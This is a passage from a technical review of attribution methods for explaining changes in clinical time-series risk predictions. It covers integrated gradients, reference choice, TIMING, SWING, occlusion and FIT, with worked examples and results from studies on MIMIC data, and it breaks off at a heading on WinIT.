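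*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an early test by Serrano and Smith. They removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the model changed its decision. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted the important ones better than ranking them by attention alone.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), extended the idea to networks with many heads and layers. In simplified form, the calculation for one layer is

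$$\bar{A} = \text{average over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+$$

where $A$ holds the layer's attention weights, $\nabla A$ holds their gradients for the chosen outcome, and the plus sign means replacing negative numbers with zero. (The original method uses a relevance score, traced back from the output, in place of the raw weight.) Each position also keeps some of its own content as it passes through a layer, so the method adds 1 to each position's link with itself. Multiplying the layers' maps together then traces the output back to the input positions.

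This removes the need to choose a head and a layer by hand. It only partly restores the direction, because it drops the negative products. A map for death shows only what supported a prediction of death, so finding what counted against it requires a second map for survival. If a recurrent network mixes information from different hours before the attention layer, the map still points to those mixed states.

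In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on patient records from MIMIC-IV. They trained models to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with the time intervals between them. They trained three models for each task: StageNet (a recurrent network), a Transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. Gradient-weighted attention needs attention weights, so it applied only to the Transformer and StageAttn, which made up six of the nine combinations of model and task.

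The other five methods were:

- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real record
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer
- GIM, which adjusts gradients to allow for the way attention redistributes weight after a change
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the record
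- Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered copies.

For about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, the team removed the features that each method marked as relevant and measured how much the predicted probability fell (comprehensiveness). They then removed the features marked as irrelevant and measured the fall again (sufficiency), which should be small. They scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and included a baseline that highlights features at random.

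| Method | Better than random | Better than integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention also beat GIM in all six pairings, and beat DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP in five each. It was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues call it the most efficient and faithful approach they tested.

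The method's speed is a clear advantage, but its lead in faithfulness over integrated gradients is thin. If the two methods were equally good and each of the six pairings were a fair coin toss, this method would still win at least four about a third of the time. The pairings also vary in quality. On length of stay, the Transformer was right only 24 percent of the time, against 59 percent for StageNet, and Fan and colleagues blame this poor training for the method's weak result there. On ketoacidosis, no model had an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.11, so the models being explained were not good at identifying the relevant patients.

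LIME did worst overall, and it did worse than random highlighting in three pairings. DeepLIFT also did worse than random highlighting in three pairings, all with attention-based models. It is worrying that a widely used method can do worse than chance on clinical data, although LIME used only 200 altered copies of each sample and might improve with more.

Fan and colleagues also reject LIME and SHAP as too slow, estimating that LIME would take 64 hours and SHAP 300 to explain all 137,778 samples for the mortality task. That makes them impractical for auditing a whole hospital's predictions, but even 300 hours is about eight seconds per sample, which would be acceptable for explaining a single alert at the bedside. The better reason to avoid them is that integrated gradients was more faithful than SHAP in seven of nine pairings and more faithful than LIME in all nine.

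The study doesn't support using ordinary attention heat maps as explanations, because raw attention weights were not among the six methods tested. Fan and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing features from trained models. They did not test whether explanations agree across retraining, so their results don't counter the findings of the retraining studies. Gradient-weighted attention could be faithful to each of 1,000 retrained models and still produce a different map for each.

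Adding attention to a model to use this method may also slightly worsen its predictions. StageAttn matched StageNet on most measures, but its F1 score for ketoacidosis was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for StageNet. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who question why attention needs to be faithful when other methods already measure an input's importance. Fan and colleagues' results suggest the main reason would be speed.

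### How to test a model

A team with its own risk model can run the retraining test together with the missing control.

1. **Retrain.** Train the same design at least eight or ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Changing the data as well, as the Korean study did, makes it harder to tell why the explanations differ.
2. **Match accuracy.** Keep the models whose accuracy on unseen patients is nearly the same. Then check that they give each patient similar risk scores, since two models can be equally accurate overall and disagree about individuals. To explain a prediction change, check that the change is similar too.
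3. **Compare rankings for each patient.** Rank the measurements by attention in every model and compute Kendall's τ for each pair of models. Ten models give 45 pairs per patient. Averaging the heat maps over patients first would hide the disagreements that Yadav and Subbian found. It is also worth counting how many of the top ten measurements two models share, because τ gives so much weight to unimportant cells.
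4. **Repeat with another attribution.** Run the same comparison on the same models and patients with integrated gradients or a removal method, using one fixed reference input.

Forward filling can make two models' rankings differ even when both used the same blood test. For example, one model might put its weight on a lactate result at 6 a.m. and the other on the copy at 7 a.m. Adding up the scores for a result and its copies before ranking avoids this problem.

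The agreement scores also need a baseline. A model that always attends to the last few hours would produce almost the same heat map for everyone, so its maps would be very similar across retraining without being informative about any particular patient. Agreement between two models' maps for the same patient should therefore be clearly higher than agreement between maps for different patients.

| Attention across models | Other attribution across models | Most likely reading |
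|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The explanation is stable, but may still be unfaithful |
| Disagrees | Agrees | The models use similar evidence and attention misrepresents it |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | The models use different evidence, or both methods are noisy |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Attention may follow a fixed pattern, or the other method is noisy |

If the models do use different evidence, a better attribution method won't make the explanations consistent. The hospital could instead use the average of the models' risk scores as the prediction and explain that. For the two models of heart rate and breathing rate, the average is $0.10 + 0.20h + 0.20r$. When both rates rise fully, the explanation attributes 0.20 of the 0.40 rise in risk to each, and it depends much less on which training run the hospital kept. However, every model has to run each time the score updates.

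## Attributing a change with gradients

For a patient's record, the gradient that Jain and Wallace compared with attention is the rate at which the risk score changes when one measurement changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every cell of the lookback window in one pass. Unlike attention weights, gradients also have a sign. However, a gradient describes only tiny changes around the current record, and clinicians usually ask about large ones.

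### The gradient at one point

Hardt and colleagues write the input gradient as

$$a_t^{t_1} = \frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t}$$

where $p_{t_1}$ is the risk score at time $t_1$ and $x_t$ is a measurement from time $t$. Their example of its weakness is a patient with a temperature of 102°F. Changing that temperature a little may hardly move the risk, because 101.9 and 102.1 are both clearly fevers. But if the patient had a temperature of 98°F when the doctor last came by, the rise since then has crossed the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the model may be very sensitive.

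Gradients can miss a large change in risk. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 at temperatures up to 100.2°F, rises in a straight line to 0.30 at 100.6°F, and is flat after that. The gradient at 102°F is zero, although the fever tripled the risk. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a failure of sensitivity, the requirement that a measurement get some credit if its difference from a reference value changes the prediction.

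The opposite error occurs in the invented model of pressure and lactate. At the patient's current record, the gradient is −0.0225 per mmHg for the current pressure and 0.225 per mmol/L for the current lactate. These have different units, but multiplying each by the change in its variable makes them comparable. The 20 mmHg fall in pressure and the 2 mmol/L rise in lactate each give 0.45. This counts the joint effect twice, as undoing each change in turn does. At the earlier, stable record, the same calculation gives 0.05 for each change and leaves out the joint effect.

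### Old measurements in a recurrent model

Time adds a complication of its own. Hardt and colleagues study it in a linear dynamical system, a stripped-down recurrent model in which

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_t \rVert^2$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of numbers, the matrix $A$ carries it from one step to the next, and $B$ adds the new measurements. The risk score is half the squared length of the state (it is not a true probability, which doesn't matter for the argument). For an input that arrived $k$ steps before the prediction, the gradient is

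$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = h_t^{\top} A^k B$$

The input's age $k$ appears only as the exponent of $A$. If the state is a single number and $A$ is 0.9, the gradient for an input from 47 hours ago is only 0.7 percent as large as a new input's. If $A$ is 1.1, it is 88 times as large. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients familiar from training recurrent networks, and they skew the explanation toward very recent or very old measurements, respectively.

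I think this is only partly a flaw in the method. When $A$ is 0.9, the model retains almost nothing of the old input, and a faithful attribution should show that. It is still a problem for a doctor who wants to know about last night. Hardt and colleagues suggest using an LSTM, whose gates can preserve old information, and restricting the explanation to recent inputs.

### Adding up gradients along a path

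Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with the flat spot by computing gradients all the way from a reference input $x'$ to the real record $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real record, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every measurement is halfway between its two values. The integral is the average gradient for measurement $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the change in that measurement.

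In the fever example, the slope between 100.2 and 100.6°F is 0.5 per degree. That interval covers a tenth of the path from 98 to 102°F, so the average gradient over the whole path is 0.05 per degree. Multiplying by 4 degrees gives 0.20, the full rise in risk.

The method is complete for any number of measurements. Over one very small step, the score changes by the sum of each measurement's gradient times the change in that measurement. Each term in the sum is attributed to its measurement, so the attributions over all the steps add up to the score at the record minus the score at the reference.

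For the pressure and lactate model, starting from the earlier values, both changes have happened to the same degree $\alpha$ at every point on the path. The gradient for the fall in pressure is therefore $0.05 + 0.40\alpha$, and

$$\int_0^1 (0.05 + 0.40\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$$

Lactate gets 0.25 by the same calculation, bringing the total to the 0.50 to be explained. This 0.25 is halfway between the gradients at the two ends, 0.05 and 0.45. The same is true in Hardt and colleagues' linear system, where the average gradient is the mean of the gradients at the reference and at the real record. This shortcut works because both formulas are quadratic. For the fever, the gradient is zero at both ends, so averaging those two gradients would miss the whole effect.

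Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to get within 5 percent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Too few steps can miss a threshold. For example, four steps at 99, 100, 101 and 102°F would all land on flat parts of the fever curve and give an attribution of zero. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference in scores, so if they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

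The straight path is also a choice. If the path first lowers the pressure and then raises the lactate, pressure gets 0.05 and lactate gets 0.45. The reverse order swaps these values, and both splits are complete. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight path with another keeps the method's basic guarantees, except possibly symmetry. Symmetry means that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit, and it was Sundararajan and colleagues' main argument for the straight path. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that do single out the straight-path method.

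An equal split follows from a convention about fairness, so it isn't necessarily medically correct, and other reasonable conventions can give different splits. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one throughout the path. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can change, as Shapley values do, gives each input half. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

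### Why the reference decides the answer

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. It's hard to think of a patient record that meets both conditions. Many applications to time series use zeros, which would literally describe a patient with a blood pressure of zero.

If the reference is zero for all four readings in the invented model, the path scales the whole record up from zero. The pressures at point $\alpha$ are $85\alpha$ and $65\alpha$, so the fall between them is $20\alpha$, and the rise in lactate is $2\alpha$. The average gradients are therefore the same as before: −0.0125 per mmHg for the current pressure, +0.0125 per mmHg for the earlier one, and ±0.125 per mmol/L for the lactates. Only the distances from the reference differ. The current pressure is 65 mmHg from zero, so its attribution is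 −0.0125 × 65 = −0.81, and the earlier pressure is 85 mmHg from zero, so its attribution is +0.0125 × 85 = +1.06.

Engineers often standardize the data first, so that zero stands for the average value. The middle column below does this, assuming averages of 80 for pressure and 1.5 for lactate.

| Reading | Reference: all zeros | Reference: average patient | Reference: earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|
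| Earlier pressure, 85 | +1.06 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Current pressure, 65 | −0.81 | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| Earlier lactate, 2 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Current lactate, 4 | +0.50 | +0.31 | +0.25 |

Every column adds up to 0.50 and is a correct calculation for the same model and patient. The first column makes a pressure of 65 look protective, as in the pressure-only model, because it compares 65 with a pressure of 0. The last column shows what has changed since the patient was stable.

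The two pressures add up to 0.25 in all three columns because each reference describes a patient whose state has not changed. Grouping by variable would therefore fix the all-zero version here, but not in a display that shows individual cells.

### Temporal integrated gradients

Hardt and colleagues automatically build the reference in the last column for real, irregular records. Temporal integrated gradients start the path from this carried-forward reference, which keeps the patient's results unchanged after the last review. In the temperature example, the 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. readings are 0.1 and 0.8 degrees above their reference values. If the model is equally sensitive to both, the 3 p.m. reading gets eight times as much credit.

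Measurements from before the review are identical in the reference and the real record, so their attributions are exactly zero. But they remain in the network's input and can affect the gradients for other measurements. The earlier pressure of 85, for example, is the reason the new reading of 65 gets 0.25. Computing an ordinary attribution with a zero reference and then deleting the old cells would instead leave −0.81 for the current pressure.

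The reference keeps the measurement pattern, so the markers for a test's presence and the time since the last event are the same at both ends of the path and also get zero attribution. The same applies to an unchanged value that merely accompanies severe illness. Hardt and colleagues found that a tidal volume (the air moved in one breath) of 500 ml was associated with high risk, although 500 ml is normal. This is partly because hospitals record tidal volume only for patients on a breathing tube, and partly because fixed-volume ventilation is more common in serious cases. If the volume was 500 ml both before and after the review, temporal integrated gradients assign it zero.

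If the patient had never had a test before the review, there is no earlier value to carry forward. Someone has to choose a substitute, such as the population average, and the explanation for that test is then a comparison with other patients instead of with the patient's own past.

### Discrete-time derivatives

Hardt and colleagues credit each new result with the whole change in risk when it arrives, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, without using the inputs' gradients. They call these changes discrete-time derivatives, and they feed their network one result per step so that each change belongs to a single result. A result's credit stays fixed as later results arrive. This is attractive at the bedside, where an explanation that changed every hour would be confusing.

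However, these differences are very noisy, because the score of a recurrent network can jitter at every step. To reduce the noise, Hardt and colleagues retrain the model with an extra penalty for movement:

$$\eta \sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2, \qquad \eta = 0.005$$

For the patient they plot, the penalty removes much of the jitter from the risk curve and keeps its overall shape. It also lowers the absolute predicted risk, which they expect may not matter for explanations based on differences.

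I'm less sure that the penalty is harmless. It applies to squared changes, so a jump of 0.50 in one step adds 0.25 before multiplying by $\eta$, while the same rise spread evenly over five steps adds 0.05. Training therefore encourages a model to react gradually, even when a single alarming result would justify a jump. The later part of the rise would then be attributed to whatever results arrived next. The explanation would be accurate for the smoothed model, but a hospital that used it to explain its original model would be describing a different model.

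### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backward through the network, but it passes down shares of the prediction instead of gradients. Yang, Tresp and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, start with the predicted probability at the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its total:

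$$R_{k \to j} = \frac{x_j w_{kj}}{\sum_i x_i w_{ki}}\, R_k$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $x_j$ is the value of input $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight between them. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 0.9 and −0.3. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and, in a recurrent network, from each time step to the previous one.

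Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM on 1,048 patients with metastatic breast cancer to predict whether doctors would choose antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. It was right for 76 percent of 150 other patients. The explanations were plausible because the features with high relevance largely agreed with clinical guidelines. For example, lung and liver metastases supported chemotherapy, and older age supported antihormone therapy. A stronger test used sequences of up to 32 handwritten digits, where an LSTM had to detect whether any were zeros. The relevance scores separated the zeros from the other digits almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.987.

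The method is less suitable for intensive care. Yang and colleagues had to sort numerical inputs such as age into groups, because the results were much less explainable when they mixed numbers with yes-or-no features. Vital signs are nearly all numbers, and grouping them would hide small changes.

A bigger concern is that when an LSTM gate multiplies a signal, relevance propagation assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Suppose a rise in lactate opens a gate that lets an earlier fall in pressure through. Relevance propagation would credit the pressure with the whole joint effect, as fixed attention weights do in RETAIN. If another network computed the same risk with pressure controlling the gate and lactate as the signal, the lactate would get the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this kind of failure with two small networks that have identical outputs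 but receive different attributions from relevance propagation and from DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients give both networks the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance.

### TIMING: holding parts of the record in place

An all-zero reference has another problem, which the small example does not show. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that shrinking an entire record toward zero keeps its shape, so the gradients never show how the prediction changes when the relation between one hour and another is disrupted. The shrunken records may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the gradients there may mean little.

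Their method, TIMING, shrinks only part of the record at a time. A random mask $M$ marks the cells to shrink, and the rest keep their real values:

$$x(\alpha) = \alpha\,(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

TIMING builds its masks from stretches of a variable's history, 10 to 48 hours long by default, because masks of scattered single cells would break up the trends. It draws a new mask at each point on the path and averages each cell's gradients over the masks that shrink it. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary integrated gradients.

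Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up completeness, so the attributions need not add up to the change in the prediction. Suppose the two inputs to the invented model are the fall in pressure $a$ and the rise in lactate $b$, with zero meaning no change. The fall in pressure gets 0.25 when a mask shrinks both inputs, and 0.45 when the mask holds lactate at its real value. If these two cases are equally common, each change gets 0.35 on average, and the attributions total 0.70 even though the prediction rose by 0.50. They can still be used to rank the changes, but a display that presents them as shares of the rise would be wrong.

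TIMING did modestly better than ordinary integrated gradients at explaining predictions of death in MIMIC-III. Jang and colleagues replaced the 50 highest-ranked cells one after another and added up how far the prediction moved. When they replaced cells with zeros, the total was 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.350 to 0.354 for masks of scattered cells and 0.366 for TIMING. When they used averages instead, it was 0.172 for integrated gradients and 0.177 for TIMING. The standard errors were about 0.02 with zeros and 0.01 with averages, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

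TIMING explains a single prediction. It can explain a prediction change through the Delta-XAI wrapper, but the reference is still zero.

### SWING: a path through the patient's own past

SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients) replaces the zeros with real data. Kim and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote TIMING, designed it specifically to explain changes in predictions and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has three parts.

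**The previous window as the reference.** SWING explains the score at a given time by starting from the lookback window that ended one step earlier. That window is a real record from the patient, and it usually differs only slightly from the current one.

**Four averaged paths.** A change has two times, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and so there are two references, $R_1$ and $R_2$, each one step before its time. Using each reference only for its own time would break completeness, because the references have different scores that don't cancel. SWING therefore integrates from both references to both windows:

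$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(R_1 \to T_2) + (R_2 \to T_2) - (R_1 \to T_1) - (R_2 \to T_1)\Big]$$

Each arrow stands for the attributions along one path. Both references now appear once with each sign, and their scores drop out.

**Paths through real windows.** If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are a day apart, a straight line between their windows passes through records that don't match the patient's history. Suppose that pressure fell once, from 85 to 65, and that the fall appears in row 40 of the earlier window and row 16 of the later one. The record halfway along the line shows pressure falling by 10 twice, 24 hours apart. SWING instead moves the window one step at a time through the patient's history and draws a short straight line between each pair of neighboring windows.

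In the earlier example, the score equals 0.02 times the latest reading plus 0.01 times the previous one. If the readings are 5, 5, 10 and 20, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.50 when the 20 arrives.

| Path | Credit to previous reading | Credit to latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ (5, 5) to $T_2$ (10, 20) | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| $R_2$ (5, 10) to $T_2$ (10, 20) | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| $R_1$ (5, 5) to $T_1$ (5, 10) | 0 | +0.10 |
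| $R_2$ (5, 10) to $T_1$ (5, 10) | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the two paths to $T_2$ gives the 20 a credit of 0.25 and the 10 a credit of 0.05. Averaging the two paths to $T_1$ also gives the 10, the latest reading at that time, a credit of 0.05. Subtracting the $T_1$ credits from the $T_2$ credits leaves the 20 with the entire rise of 0.25 and the older readings with zero. An all-zero reference gave credits of +0.40, −0.10 and −0.05, which are much harder to explain to a doctor. With only one reference per time, the credits would have added up to 0.15, leaving out 0.10 of the rise.

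SWING's attributions can also hide changes that cancel out. If the readings are 30, 30, 10 and 20, the score is 0.50 both before and after the 20 arrives. The latest reading has doubled, which adds 0.20, and a 30 has dropped out of the window, which subtracts 0.20. By the same formula, SWING gives every reading zero. These zeros correctly add up to no change in the score, but they don't show a doctor why it stayed the same.

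Kim and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- Online completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction change.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Skew-symmetry: swapping the two times reverses the signs, as long as the outcome being explained stays the same.

The second guarantee doesn't make explanations agree after retraining, since retrained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. None of the three guarantees covers how to divide a joint effect. For the patient with falling pressure and rising lactate, if the readings were stable beforehand, SWING gives 0.25 to each change, as ordinary integration from the earlier values does.

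### Removing SWING's parts

Kim and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it, using an LSTM on MIMIC-III and comparing predictions made 24 hours apart. As in their Dynamask test, they measured how much forward-filling altered the prediction change, first for the 50 highest-ranked cells and then for the 50 lowest-ranked. A good ranking produces a large effect for the highest-ranked cells and a small one for the lowest-ranked. Both measurements are reported multiplied by 1,000.

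| Version | Highest-ranked 50 | Lowest-ranked 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWING | 41.07 | 60.29 |
| One reference per time, no averaging | 55.01 | 71.01 |
| No past window as reference | 40.55 | 80.62 |
| No past window as reference, no paths through real windows | 45.82 | 104.05 |
| Reference 0 steps back | 33.80 | 82.28 |
| Reference 3 steps back | 42.00 | 68.53 |
| Reference 10 steps back | 41.02 | 76.55 |

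The clearest result is in the last column, where full SWING is the best at identifying cells that don't matter. Both the past reference and the real windows seem to contribute. In the first column, dropping the four-path average raises the score from 41.07 to 55.01, so including the average lowers the effect by about a quarter. Kim and colleagues call this a small margin, which seems to understate it. The average is still useful if the numbers must add up to the prediction change, but a team that only wants a list of the most important measurements might do better without it.

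In every version in the table, the 50 lowest-ranked cells affected the prediction change more than the 50 highest-ranked ones, the reverse of what a ranking should do. When the two times were only one hour apart, the highest-ranked cells had the larger effect under full SWING (23.87 versus 17.76). I would trust full SWING more for hour-to-hour changes than for changes over a whole day. The ablation doesn't cover the one-hour interval, where a path through real windows has at most two segments and probably matters less.

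TIMING shows the same trade-off. When run through the wrapper, it scored 58.83 on the highest-ranked cells over 24 hours, well above SWING, but 97.93 on the lowest-ranked. SWING takes 0.35 seconds per explanation and TIMING takes 0.10, a difference too small to matter at the bedside. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* applies the full version of SWING to data-center monitoring, but its experiments don't establish that SWING is the most faithful method.

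## Attributing a change by removing or replacing measurements

Removal methods need only a model's output, unlike SWING and the other gradient methods, which need access to a network's inner workings. An analyst runs the model on the real record, runs it again with a measurement removed, and compares the two risk scores. This also works for models that have no gradients, such as the boosted decision trees that slightly outscored both networks on HiRID. But most models can't process a record with a gap, so the analyst has to fill it with another value, and the result depends heavily on which value is used.

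### Occlusion and the replacement value

In *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) borrowed feature occlusion from image recognition, where researchers blank out part of a picture and check whether the classifier's output changes. Their LSTM used six hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient would start or stop a treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, between six and ten hours later. They scaled the variables to run from 0 to 1, replaced one variable at a time with random numbers from that range, and measured how much accuracy fell.

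Removing a single variable lowered the area under the ROC curve by up to 0.30 for predictions of stopping ventilation, but never by as much as 0.02 for predictions of stopping vasopressors. Suresh and colleagues suggest that clinical judgment plays a large part in such decisions. Alternatively, the variables may contain overlapping information, so that removing any one of them has little effect.

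These figures describe accuracy across all patients, so they can't explain one patient's score. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the method that records how far a single prediction moves when a random number replaces one reading. Random numbers are often poor replacements. For example, if the recorded temperatures run from 90 to 110°F, half of the random replacements are above 100°F.

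The same team therefore introduced augmented feature occlusion, which draws the replacement from real values of that variable in the dataset. Each value is realistic for some patient but may not fit this one. For example, a pressure of 120 would be odd between two readings of 65.

For the invented model of pressure and lactate, the table shows how the risk of 0.60 changes when different values replace the current pressure of 65.

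| Replacement for the current pressure | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Zero mmHg | +1.46 |
| Average patient (80) | −0.34 |
| This patient's average (75) | −0.23 |
| Last reading (85) | −0.45 |
| Draws from a generative model (averaging 82) | −0.38 |

Setting the pressure to zero gives a "risk" of 2.06, which is meaningless because a risk cannot exceed 1. A real network would keep its output between 0 and 1, but that output would be just as meaningless. Replacing the low reading with the patient's own average undoes only half of the fall, because the average includes the low reading. Replacing it with the previous reading best suits a question about change, since this shows what the model would predict if the pressure had not fallen.

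A generative model is a second network, trained on patient records to produce plausible values for missing measurements. Unlike filling in the last reading, it can account for a trend that was already under way. However, the explanation then depends on both networks, and an error in the generative model can be mistaken for a finding about the predictive model.

### FIT: how much a new measurement explains on its own

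Tonekaboni and Joshi had also worked on the Toronto interviews. Their 2020 method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), scores a new measurement by how much of the latest shift in the prediction it can reproduce without the other new measurements:

$$I(S,t) = \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \parallel p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \parallel p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

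Here $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to time $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ is the chosen measurement or measurements at that time. The first term is the full shift since the previous time step. The second is the shift that remains unexplained when the model has only the chosen measurements and the earlier record.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability $p$ in the first distribution and $q$ in the second, it is

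$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal.

In the pressure and lactate model, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.60, so the full shift is $0.60 \ln 6 + 0.40 \ln(0.40/0.90) = 0.75$. Suppose unknown values stay at their last reading. With only the new pressure, the risk is 0.15, which leaves 0.53 of the shift unexplained, so pressure scores 0.22. Lactate also scores 0.22. Together they score the full 0.75, and the 0.31 beyond the sum of their separate scores is attributed to the pair.

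That remainder reflects the nonlinearity of the divergence as well as any interaction. If the model added 0.25 for each change, either change alone would score 0.62, and the remainder would be −0.49 even though the model has no joint effect. The negative remainder in this case means only that the two scores overlap.

Scoring groups of measurements is still one of FIT's strengths. Because FIT covers only the newest measurements, a record with 32 variables has 496 pairs to check, compared with about 1.2 million in the full 48-hour window. A hospital could also define a few groups in advance, such as the results of one blood panel.

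### What FIT's generator adds

FIT normally fills in the unknown measurements with draws from a generative model conditioned on the chosen measurement. It runs the risk model on each draw and averages the outputs. If blood pressure has fallen, for example, the generative model may produce raised lactate values, because the two often occur together.

This can change the scores a lot. Suppose that, after a fall in pressure, the generator leaves lactate at 2 half the time and raises it to 4 the other half. The average risk with only the new pressure is then 0.375 instead of 0.15, and pressure's score rises from 0.22 to 0.65, although the risk model is unchanged.

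With the same generator, a variable that the model ignores can still receive credit. If the risk were $0.10 + 0.50b$, it would depend only on the rise in lactate, but pressure would still score 0.62 because the fall in pressure helps the generator predict lactate. A doctor might find that score informative, but it doesn't faithfully describe how the model computes risk.

Using the last reading instead would avoid this problem, but FIT performed much worse that way in a simulated test. Its area under the precision-recall curve for finding the right cells was 0.15 with the generator and 0.03 with either the last reading or the average.

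FIT scores also don't show whether the risk rose or fell. If the patient recovered and the risk fell from 0.60 to 0.10, the full shift would still be positive, at +0.55. A negative score means that the measurement alone moves the prediction further from its new value, not that it lowers the risk.

Changes that cancel out are a particular problem for FIT. Suppose a fall in pressure raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.50, and a better oxygen level brings it back to 0.30 in the same hour. The total change in risk is zero, and pressure scores −0.08. Oxygen's score is also negative, so both rank below measurements that had no effect. An analyst can tell whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk by comparing the earlier risk with the risk when only that measurement is added, both of which FIT already computes.

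### How FIT performed

Tonekaboni and colleagues began with simulated data, where they knew which cells were responsible. In the easiest test, a label switched from 0 to 1 when a spike appeared in one of three variables. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.866, slightly below 0.894 for ordinary occlusion and 0.932 for augmented occlusion.

The two harder tests used a hidden state that determined which variable the label depended on. The correct answer was the newly relevant variable at the moment the state changed. FIT's scores of 0.171 and 0.159 were low, but far higher than those of the other methods, none of which scored above 0.048.

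The definition of a correct answer also favors FIT. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) used a later version of the first of these tests, in which the relevant variable counts as correct at every time step because the label always depends on it. By that standard, integrated gradients scored 0.79 and FIT no more than 0.70. The original definition seems better for a doctor who wants to know what changed, while the later one is better for finding everything the model uses.

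Using MIMIC-III, the FIT team trained one network to predict death in the next 48 hours and another to predict treatments such as ventilation. They replaced each of the highest-scoring measurements with the previous reading and recorded how much the area under the ROC curve fell.

| Task and measurements replaced | FIT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Death, top 5 percent overall | 0.046 | 0.045 (DeepLIFT) |
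| Death, top 50 per patient | 0.133 | 0.095 (occlusion) |
| Treatments, top 5 percent overall | 0.024 | 0.028 (LIME) |
| Treatments, top 50 per patient | 0.050 | 0.072 (Gradient SHAP) |

Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. FIT was clearly better only in the second row, where the standard errors were 0.025 for FIT and 0.042 for occlusion. That row covers only patients whose predicted risk of death changed by more than 0.85 during the 48 hours. Explaining change matters most for these patients, but few patients change that much, and the result may not hold for smaller changes.

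The method is fast enough to be practical. Once the generator had been trained, scoring every variable at every hour took 353 seconds for a batch of 200 patients, or less than two seconds each.

### WinIT: effects that arrive late

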